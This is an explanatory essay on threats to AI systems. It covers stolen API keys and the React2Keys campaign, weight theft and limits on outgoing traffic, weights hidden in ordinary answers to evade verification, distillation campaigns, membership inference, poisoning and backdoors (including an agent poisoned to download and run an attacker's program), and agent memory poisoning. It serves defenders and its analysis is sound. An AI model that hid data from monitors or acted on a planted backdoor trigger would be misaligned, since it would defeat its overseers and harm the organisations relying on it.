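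CloudSEK's researchers got into an attacker's infrastructure and recovered a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data and more than 900,000 files of tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026). The attacker's main run, from 9 to 19 November, took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers, which CloudSEK tied to at least 400 organisations. These numbers are better evidence of harm than a honeypot count because they come from the attacker's record of real victims.

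The attacker found new targets by checking public records of website security certificates every three minutes, so a new site could come under attack within minutes of going live. Nexo Causal's *Campanha React2Keys usa IA para roubar credenciais de 400 organizações* (2026) adds that only about 3% of the domains checked passed the attacker's screening. Once inside a server, the software read the files and settings where applications keep their keys, and in some cases went on to the victim's databases, code and cloud accounts. The attacker used one stolen credential to open a service that stored an organisation's other secrets, and took everything in it.

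The AI credentials included keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini, and login tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The total of 50,000 also includes cloud, database, payment and cryptocurrency credentials, so it is not a count of stolen AI accounts. Neither Nexo Causal nor IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) gives a separate figure for AI.

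The attacker treated AI keys as valuable. IntelFusions reports that the software estimated what every stolen secret was worth, tested the most valuable ones first, and tried AI keys against about ten providers. It also ran Claude Code on victims' subscriptions. Amazon's service requires a form describing the intended use before an account can use Anthropic's models. If a stolen cloud account lacked that permission, a script used the victim's credentials to fill in the form, so a company can be billed for a model it has never used.

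Stolen access also helped the campaign grow. The attacker used stolen cloud accounts to scan for more victims, and at least one scanning program ran inside a victim's own account. It is less clear whether stolen AI access did the same. CloudSEK says AI tools automated much of the operation, and the attacker was certainly running models at victims' expense. But Nexo Causal notes that the research does not identify the models or explain what AI did at each step. The stolen models may have helped write or run the attack software, or the attacker may have used them for something else.

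*React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attacker as stockpiling valuable credentials as well as testing them, so some victims may still have time to cancel a stolen key before anyone uses it. Patching the original flaw would not be enough, because the stolen keys still work afterwards. The attacker also added a login key to compromised servers, which gives continued access after the patch.

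### How common is it, and do attackers run up bills on purpose?

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) draws on the large security company's own observations between July 2025 and June 2026, which it matched to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. Techniques for gaining some level of access to a model made up 16% of the ATLAS techniques CrowdStrike observed. Techniques for disrupting or damaging a victim's AI systems, which ATLAS groups as "impact", made up 8%.

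These percentages are shares of techniques, not of break-ins, so they do not mean that 16% of attacks involved stolen AI access. CrowdStrike also counted cases in which attackers used AI as a tool against other targets. The access category is broader than LLMjacking. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, an intruder exploited a flaw in AI server software and then used the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

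The most common impact technique was cost harvesting, which CrowdStrike defines as deliberately pushing a victim's AI services beyond normal use to cause financial harm. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, distinguishes this from LLMjacking, in which the attacker wants to use the model rather than make the victim pay. The two are difficult to tell apart in practice because both produce the same sudden rise in requests and large bill.

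In CrowdStrike's main example, from May 2026, an intruder with a stolen long-term key tried to use the models in a company's cloud account but received an error because nobody had completed the required form. The intruder created temporary credentials with full administrative rights, probably used them to submit the form, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to limit them.

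Most of these requests looked like they came from paying customers. They varied in length and used many models in many regions. The intruder also sent tiny test messages to one large model, apparently to check that the service was still running. Someone who only wanted to waste the victim's money would have little reason to do that, so the bill was more likely a by-product of resale.

CrowdStrike's figures give good reason to expect attackers to run up victims' AI bills, but they are weaker evidence that many do so out of malice. A threat model can still include attacks made out of malice, because they require no more skill than attacks made for profit and the same defences limit both.

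### What the retailer could lose

Researchers at Sysdig, the cloud security company where Morin works, estimated in May 2024 that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. Later that year they raised the figure to over $100,000 for a more expensive model. Both estimates were worst cases, which assumed that the thief used the models as heavily as the provider would allow. Kirk gives more recent figures from actual bills. A software architect was billed $25,000 in April 2026, and an organisation ran up nearly $1 million in charges before it discovered and contained the fraud. Two cases cannot show what a typical victim loses, but they show that real losses can reach the scale of the early estimates.

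The retailer can estimate its worst-case loss by multiplying the supplier's daily spending limit on the key by the number of days the retailer takes to notice the theft and cancel the key. If the limit is $2,000 and the retailer takes three days, the estimate is $6,000.

- The retailer's loss is the daily cap times the number of days: $2,000 × 3 = $6,000.
- The thief's income is that loss times the resale price as a share of the normal price. At half price, this is $6,000 × 0.5 = $3,000.

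The calculation assumes the thief uses the whole cap every day and sells all of it. The table changes one or two conditions at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Stolen use per day | Days | Retailer's loss | Thief's income at half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2,000 | 3 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Cap lowered to $500 | $500 | 3 | $1,500 | $750 |
| Key cancelled after one day | $2,000 | 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
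| Both changes | $500 | 1 | $500 | $250 |
| Nobody notices for 30 days | $2,000 | 30 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Key works only from the retailer's servers | $0 | 3 | $0 | $0 |
| Key can also raise its own cap, to $20,000 | $20,000 | 3 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

A thief who resold $6,000 of access would earn between $2,400 and $3,600 at silver.inc's discounts, or between $600 and $1,800 at the discounts Kirk found. The retailer loses $6,000 whatever the resale price, and would lose the same to a saboteur who sold nothing. A team that judged the threat only by what the thief could earn would underestimate the damage.

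A daily spending cap is the simplest protection because it works even if nobody is watching. At $2,000 a day, a thief would need 500 days to run up a bill of $1 million, so the organisation in Kirk's example presumably had a far higher limit or none. But a cap can also turn a theft into an outage. If each request cost one cent, a burst like the one CrowdStrike recorded would reach a $2,000 cap in two minutes, or a $500 cap in 30 seconds, and the retailer's customers would have no assistant for the rest of the day. The retailer should therefore set the cap somewhat above its spending on its busiest normal day, and decide in advance who can replace the key and restore the service.

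Faster detection helps without this drawback. Individual requests may look legitimate, as Shivam explains, so the retailer has to look for changes in the pattern of use, such as a sudden rise, an unfamiliar model or region, or activity at odd hours. These changes are easier to spot because the retailer's assistant does only one job. If the assistant always uses the same model, a single request for a different one is a reason to investigate. The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Morin recommends that security and finance staff both review unexpected spending, since an accountant who sees a higher bill may assume that more customers are using the assistant.

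The key's scope (what it can do and from where) makes the largest difference in the table. Kirk recommends restricting keys to known internet addresses, so that a copied key fails anywhere else. This would protect the retailer if a thief copied the key from a developer's laptop. It would not help much if an intruder could run code on the retailer's server, as the React2Keys attacker did on other servers. The requests would then come from a permitted address. Limiting the key to the one model the assistant needs would also make it less attractive to resellers, whose customers want a choice of models.

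A key with broad permissions can also increase the harm from a theft. The holder of the key in the last row of the table can change the account's settings, so the cap is no longer a real limit. The May 2026 intruder gained that kind of power by using a stolen key to create administrative credentials. The retailer should check that the assistant's key can only send requests to the model, and should keep the power to raise the cap in a separate account. Other copies of the key need the same care, including any held by an outside supplier.

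None of this stops someone from using the model through the shop's own chat window. A visitor could ask the support assistant to write essays or computer code, and a program could send it thousands of these requests. The application would pass them on with a valid key from a permitted address. The retailer's instructions to the model would make this access less convenient than a stolen key, but Cohen and Fogel found attackers looking for unprotected chatbots like this one. The retailer therefore needs to limit each customer's use of the chat, in addition to the cap on the key.

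## Gains from copying the model or extracting what it knows

A thief who runs a model on someone else's account loses access when the owner cancels the key. An attacker who copies the model, or information held in it, keeps the copy. Four things are worth copying:

- The weights let their holder run the exact model without its owner.
- An imitation has some of the model's abilities. Attackers make one by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
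- The training data may include personal records or material that cost the owner a lot to collect.
- The system prompt and configuration show how the owner set up the application.

The retailer in the running example has only the last of these, because it rents its model. Anyone who wanted an imitation would copy the supplier's model directly. An open-weight model's weights are not secret, because its developer has published them for anyone to download. But a company that trains an open model further on its own records needs to protect the new weights, which may reveal those records.

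### What stolen weights add to ordinary access

Anyone can pay to use most leading models, so stealing one is worthwhile only if it offers something more. One gain is unlimited private use, since no supplier counts the requests, keeps logs or closes the account. But the thief has to pay for the hardware to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so loading it onto chips that hold 200 gigabytes each would take at least ten of them. A small-time criminal would therefore do better to buy stolen access than to steal the weights, which are better suited to an organisation with its own data centre.

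The thief can also remove the safeguards. Hosted models are usually protected both by training to refuse certain requests and by the supplier's filters and monitoring. Copying the weights does not copy the filters or monitoring, and the thief can weaken the trained refusals by training the model further.

A local copy is useful for preparing attacks as well. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a method for making an image classifier fail. The attacker uses the weights to calculate how a change in each pixel would affect the model's error, called the loss (L), then moves every pixel a small distance (ε) in the direction that increases it:

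x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. Without the weights, an attacker has to estimate the right changes from repeated queries, which the owner can log. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need those queries, so the owner may see nothing until the attack is ready. But Smith and Ingram warn that such mathematical attacks may fail in real conditions, and that an intruder who already has access to a system often has more practical ways to disrupt it.

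States may have a stronger motive than any of these, because they could use a stolen model to speed up their own AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states, expect a leading model's value to come increasingly from the research it does inside the laboratory. If the laboratory kept such a model for internal use, a state might have no way to get it except by stealing it.

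### How long the weights take to move

The weights of a large model are unusually big for something worth stealing, which gives defenders an advantage. Network speeds are in bits per second and file sizes are in bytes, with eight bits to a byte. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each:

- The size is 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.
- At 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second, the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
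- At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, it takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

At the higher speed, a thief could copy the weights while the staff were at home, but at the lower speed the security team would have more than two weeks to notice. Developers therefore limit the traffic leaving the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes preliminary controls of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attack goes undetected.

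The protection depends heavily on size. The table applies the same calculation to other cases. The third row uses the parameter count of Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*.

| What the attacker copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
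| The same model at one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | 51.9 days |
| 3 billion parameters, two bytes each | 6 GB | 48 seconds | 80 minutes |
| A system prompt of about 1,000 words | 6 kB | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a hundredth of a second |

The second row matters because an intruder may be able to compress the weights before sending them. Storing each parameter less precisely makes the model smaller, often with only a slight loss of accuracy. A team that bases its traffic limit on the size of the original file could therefore overestimate how long it has to respond. The fourth row shows that a traffic limit gives little protection to a company with a small model.

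The limit must also leave room for the system's legitimate output. A connection of 10 megabits per second carries at most 108 gigabytes a day, but the provider of a large public service may send out several hundred. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs. To keep the outputs small, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning or summarising results before anything leaves the protected area. A network limit doesn't stop someone from taking a backup out of the building on a drive.

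### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls the server running the model can steal the weights without a separate connection by hiding them in answers to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) examines this kind of theft. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random from several plausible ones. The attacker can make these choices instead, so that the sequence of tokens encodes a piece of the weights while the answer still looks ordinary to a reader.

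Their defence has a second, trusted server repeat the calculation with the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices. If nobody has tampered with the first server's output, the two servers should nearly always produce the same tokens. Small differences in hardware and software can still change a close choice, and an attacker can hide some data among the resulting mismatches.

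Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it left the attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. For a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, this is less than 5 gigabytes, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the owner might have replaced the model. The 200-day figure is extrapolated from much smaller models, but it shows how a defence can be useful without stopping the leak completely.

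The same defence is much weaker at protecting small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a statistical test that a provider can run after every response while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. The test quickly caught attackers who ignored the seed. Some who accounted for the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for at least 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes of weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit secret key would take only about 8,500.

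### Copying abilities by asking questions

An attacker who cannot reach the weights can still learn from the model's answers. For a simple model, the answers may be enough to recover every parameter. Suppose a bank's fraud detector multiplies each of 20 numbers (x) by a weight (w), adds a constant (b) and converts the total into a probability (p). The attacker can reverse the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

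This equation has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries would reveal them all if the detector returned exact probabilities. Rounding the probabilities, or returning only "fraud" or "not fraud", would make the attack harder.

A large language model has far too many parameters for this approach, and most services return text with little information about probabilities. A copier instead collects the model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This imitation improves mainly in the areas the copier asked about. The copier still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it.

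Laboratories regularly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that month, accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from Claude.

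| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies on political subjects that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use as an agent |

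The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. The laboratories reached Claude through resellers. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, as Just Security notes.

In some prompts, the laboratories asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave them worked solutions as well as results. In others, they used Claude as a grader so that its scores could guide another model's training. Anthropic identified the laboratories partly by matching request data to the public profiles of their staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

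A later campaign targeted reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI explains in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September) that this reasoning can reveal information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce a model's abilities. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain text. The model could read the encrypted reasoning, so they did not have to break the encryption. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

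OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company shut the campaign down. An average of four prompts per user over two days would not trigger any sensible limit on a single account, so a supplier can find such a campaign only by noticing what the accounts have in common.

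### How much ability the copying transfers

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies say distillation has greatly reduced the time and money these companies need to train a leading model.

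Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks the effect is real but smaller. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to have a noticeable effect. But the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns would have produced roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers in one stage of its training. The copied material could therefore have helped considerably if the laboratories worked out how to use it, since outputs from a stronger model sometimes make the model trained on them worse.

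The main disagreement is about what happens after a model has learned from the examples. Leading laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Lambert argues that the model has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the computing power, so another model's answers can't replace this work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that copied data gives a model an efficient start in reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese laboratories' progress.

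Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The three agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the timing makes an effect from Fable 5 unlikely. Moonshot has denied that K3 is a distilled copy and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. When the accusations first appeared in July, OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

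The later disclosures only partly answer that objection. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence for this. The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong. These problems are a reason to be cautious about claims that particular data produced a particular model, but they cast little doubt on the existence of the campaigns, which several companies have described from their own records.

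Both sides also have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports, while Lambert builds open models and benefits from the freedom to train on other models' outputs. On the present evidence, Lambert's position is more convincing. The campaigns were large enough to save a competent laboratory time in specific areas such as coding, but nobody has shown that they could replace the rest of its work.

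A supplier can include distillation in its threat model without settling the dispute, since even a modest saving can justify the price of the queries. It still has to decide how much to inconvenience honest customers. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, comparing records with other companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Altered answers could harm a legitimate customer suspected by mistake, particularly if the customer had no way to tell. Lambert doubts that any supplier can fully prevent distillation while still selling access.

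Anthropic argues that a model distilled from another is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. This is plausible because a copier collects useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals. But the distilled model's behaviour also depends on the copier's own training, and Anthropic's disclosure includes no measurements of how the resulting models behave.

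### What a model reveals about its training data

A model can also leak information about its training data. The NCSC distinguishes membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the data, from model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct examples of the data.

Membership inference works because models often perform better on examples they were trained on. As Smith and Ingram explain, the attacker submits a record and checks the model's confidence, since a high score suggests that the record was in the training data. With a language model, the attacker can measure how predictable a passage is to the model. A famous quotation would be predictable in any case, so it helps to compare the result with that of a second model that was not trained on the passage.

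How useful it is to learn that someone's record was in the training data depends on what membership reveals. If a clinic had trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, membership would matter a great deal because it would reveal a diagnosis. Suppose, using invented figures, that the clinic trained on the records of 1,000 patients from a town of 100,000 people, and that the attacker has a test that flags 60% of those patients and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

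- The test correctly flags 1,000 × 0.60 = 600 patients.
- It wrongly flags 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950 other people.
- A flagged person is therefore a patient in 600 of 5,550 cases, or about 11%.

This test would be a poor way to search the whole town for patients. But if the attacker already thought there was a 50% chance that a particular neighbour was a patient, a positive result would raise it to about 92%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make the test dangerous for the whole town as well, because 86% of the people it flagged would be patients. A team testing its own model should therefore measure how many members an attacker can identify at a very low false-alarm rate, since an average accuracy score can hide this risk.

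Model inversion aims to recover the content of the training data. Smith and Ingram cite a 2015 experiment in which Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model, and much clearer reconstructions by Zhang and colleagues in 2020. An attacker can reconstruct a face by repeatedly adjusting an image to maximise the model's confidence that it shows the chosen person. The result may be a likeness rather than an actual training photograph, but that is enough to harm the person's privacy. Attackers can recover training data more directly from language models, which can memorise passages, especially ones that appear many times in the data, and repeat them word for word.

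The retailer would take on this risk if it trained a model on its customers' past chats. The application currently looks up records as needed, so the retailer can restrict which records each customer may see. It could not restrict information a model had memorised in the same way. Information that only some users may see should therefore stay in a database and out of the training data.

### Is a secret system prompt an asset?

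Many developers instruct their model not to reveal its system prompt. A team can test whether this secrecy protects anything by asking what an attacker could do if the prompt were published. The table applies this test to things the retailer might have put in its prompt.

| In the prompt | What a reader would gain | What protects the retailer better than secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's tone and greeting | Almost nothing | Nothing needed |
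| The $50 refund limit | The largest amount worth requesting | The payment system, which enforces the limit |
| Complaints that need no proof | A guide to making false claims | Checks against the order and the customer's past refunds |
| The name of the supplier's model | A chance to practise attacks on the same model | Limits on what the assistant's account can do |
| The paid key | Use of the model at the retailer's expense | Keeping the key in the application, where the model never sees it |

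An attacker who steals the prompt gains only what it contains, and the retailer has better ways to protect nearly all of that than keeping the prompt secret. Secrecy is also unreliable, because the model has to read the prompt to follow it, and an instruction not to repeat the text is open to the same attacks as any other instruction. A filter that looks for exact sentences from the prompt would miss a translation or a summary. Limits on outgoing traffic don't help either, because the prompt fits in a single chat reply.

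The case for treating a prompt as an asset is strongest for companies whose product is mostly a prompt. A competitor who obtained it could save months of testing, although any paying customer could see much of the product's behaviour. Keeping a prompt private can also slow attackers down, since according to the NCSC, attacks often begin with gathering information about the system. The retailer therefore has no reason to publish its prompt, but it should design the assistant as if every customer had read it.

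## Gains from changing what the model says or decides

Some attackers want a particular output, such as an approved payment, a missed virus or a favourable recommendation, or want the service to stop working. They have no use for a copy of the model or for anyone's account. The value of a changed output depends on who acts on it, so a threat model should start by identifying who that is.

| Output | Who acts on it | What an attacker gains by changing it |
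|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | The payment system, automatically | Payments it would have stopped |
| Malware verdict | Antivirus software | A malicious program that runs undetected |
| Product recommendation | A shopper | Sales |
| Suggested code | A programmer who accepts it | A weakness in every system that runs the code |
| Security alert | Staff who investigate it | Time before anyone responds |

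A person who checks each output before acting on it makes an attack less valuable, but only if that person can recognise a wrong answer. Shoppers, for example, often ask an assistant because they don't know which product is best.

### What a wrong decision is worth

Suppose criminals attempt $10 million of fraud against a bank each year, and the bank's detector misses 5% of it. An attack on the detector then raises that share to 6%.

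- Before the attack, $10 million × 0.05 = $500,000 gets through.
- After the attack, $10 million × 0.06 = $600,000 gets through.
- The attack is worth $100,000 a year to the fraudsters.

The answer is the same whether the bank spent $50,000 or $5 million building the detector. A team that ranks its models by development cost could easily overlook a cheap one that controls a lot of money.

The calculation also shows that a successful attack can be hard to notice in the bank's overall miss rate. If one gang makes a tenth of the attempts, it has to raise its own success rate from 5% to 15% to gain the whole $100,000, but the overall miss rate rises by only one percentage point. Breaking the losses down by type of payment or by receiving account would make the change easier to see.

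*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, tells teams to ask how they would find out about wrong outputs that cause no reported errors. The bank would probably find out when a customer complained some weeks later.

### Crafted inputs to a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "fraud" and "genuine". In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input, without altering the model, until the classifier puts it in the wrong category.

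An attacker without the model's weights needs to be able to submit inputs and see the resulting decisions. Smith and Ingram describe methods that use these results to estimate the boundary between two decisions. In a much simplified example, a detector passes a $1 payment and refuses an otherwise identical one for $1,000. The attacker tries an amount halfway between, sees whether it passes, and repeats the process on the half of the range that contains the limit. After ten attempts, the attacker knows the limit to within about a dollar.

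Real detectors combine many features, so the search takes longer, and the fraudster may lose an account with each attempt. The fraudster also has less freedom than a researcher who can alter every pixel of a photograph, because the money still has to reach an account the fraudster controls.

Each crafted input changes only one decision, but an attacker can reuse a working method until the owner retrains the model or changes the rules around it. Marshall and colleagues suggest a minimum delay between queries to slow the search for such a method, though the delay does not help against an attacker who practises on a similar model elsewhere. They also suggest an alert when different classifiers disagree strongly about the same input. Finally, they recommend models in which adding harmless features can never make an input look safer, so that an attacker can't disguise a malicious program by padding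 it with innocent code.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons the training data changes the model's behaviour for everyone who uses it. Marshall and colleagues give the example of someone who submits legitimate antivirus software as a malware sample. If a malware detector is trained on the false label, it may remove the antivirus program from customers' computers. Other attackers only want to ruin the data, for instance by breaking into a website that publishes oil prices a company uses to train its model.

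A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, as is normal in development.

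The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They then measured the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

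With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

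Further clean training weakened the effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

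Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when it encountered a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own staff would supply in their normal work.

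| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The measure still suits a threat model because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a technical manual might. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached only 3.2% with the file path on the largest model.

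Normal testing would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they almost never produced the command without the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the malicious command has to appear eventually, whatever triggers it.

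The attack weakened sharply with less poison. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, one two-hundredth of the original amount, success with the rare string fell from 20% to 1.4% in the run they used for comparison. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but they were training a very simple behaviour into models that had not yet gone through post-training, so their figure is a poor guide to what other backdoors require. The minimum for a useful attack is still unknown, because Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of the lower amounts and did not try the stronger file-path trigger there.

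### Getting poison into the training data

An outsider also has to get the documents into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines website comments as a route. The researchers made local copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, replaced real comments in the copies with their own text, and ran the copies through an open model's data filters.

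- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality.
- The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Only about 6,500 of those pages would accept a comment, a number that automated software could easily handle. The estimate may still overstate the attacker's chances, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam filters and moderators might have intervened. Their comments were also short, readable questions and answers, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues used were much longer and ended in gibberish. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues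 found that this rewriting removed such gibberish but kept about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose.

False claims can be commercially useful. Researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, removed most of this effect, leaving the figures at 54.0% and 51.3%, though more of it remained in the smallest model.

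Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with their backdoor strongest in the largest model. A general preference may be easier for later training to remove than a rule tied to a rare trigger, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Either way, whatever survives later training lasts as long as the model is in use, and may return in the next version if the developer trains on the same data. The retailer could do little beyond asking its supplier where the training data came from and testing the assistant's answers about products it sells.

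### Poisoned memory and reference documents

Poisoning an agent's memory requires no influence over training. An assistant with memory saves facts and instructions from one session and adds relevant ones to later prompts. The attack has four steps, and it can fail at each:

1. The attacker puts text where the agent will read it.
2. The agent saves the text, or a summary of it.
3. A later request causes the application to retrieve the saved entry.
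4. The model acts on it.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier research for assuming that attackers could reach the memory store directly or make the agent save the same text hundreds of times. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues assumed that the attacker was only an ordinary user of a hospital agent. The agent answered questions about patients' records, and all staff shared its memory. The attacker told the agent that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. If a colleague later asked about the first patient's stay in intensive care, the agent might answer from the wrong record.

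The researchers tried 50 versions of the attack on two small models. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong record.

| State of the memory | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty at the start, 3 entries retrieved | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct entries, 3 retrieved | 6% | 0% |
| Six correct entries, 5 retrieved | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct entries, 10 retrieved | 38% | 27% |

Six correct entries stopped most of the attacks, although only two of them were about the patient in the question. The application retrieved the entries whose wording was closest to the question. The question mentioned only that patient's number, so correct entries about the patient matched it better than poisoned entries that also mentioned a second patient. When the application retrieved more entries, it picked up poisoned ones again. Increasing the number of poisoned prompts from two to four made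 no significant difference.

The researchers infer that a real hospital, with far more records, would be much harder to attack. That seems right for patients staff often ask about, but a newly admitted patient would have no correct entries to compete with the false one. The experiment also covered only one pair of patients.

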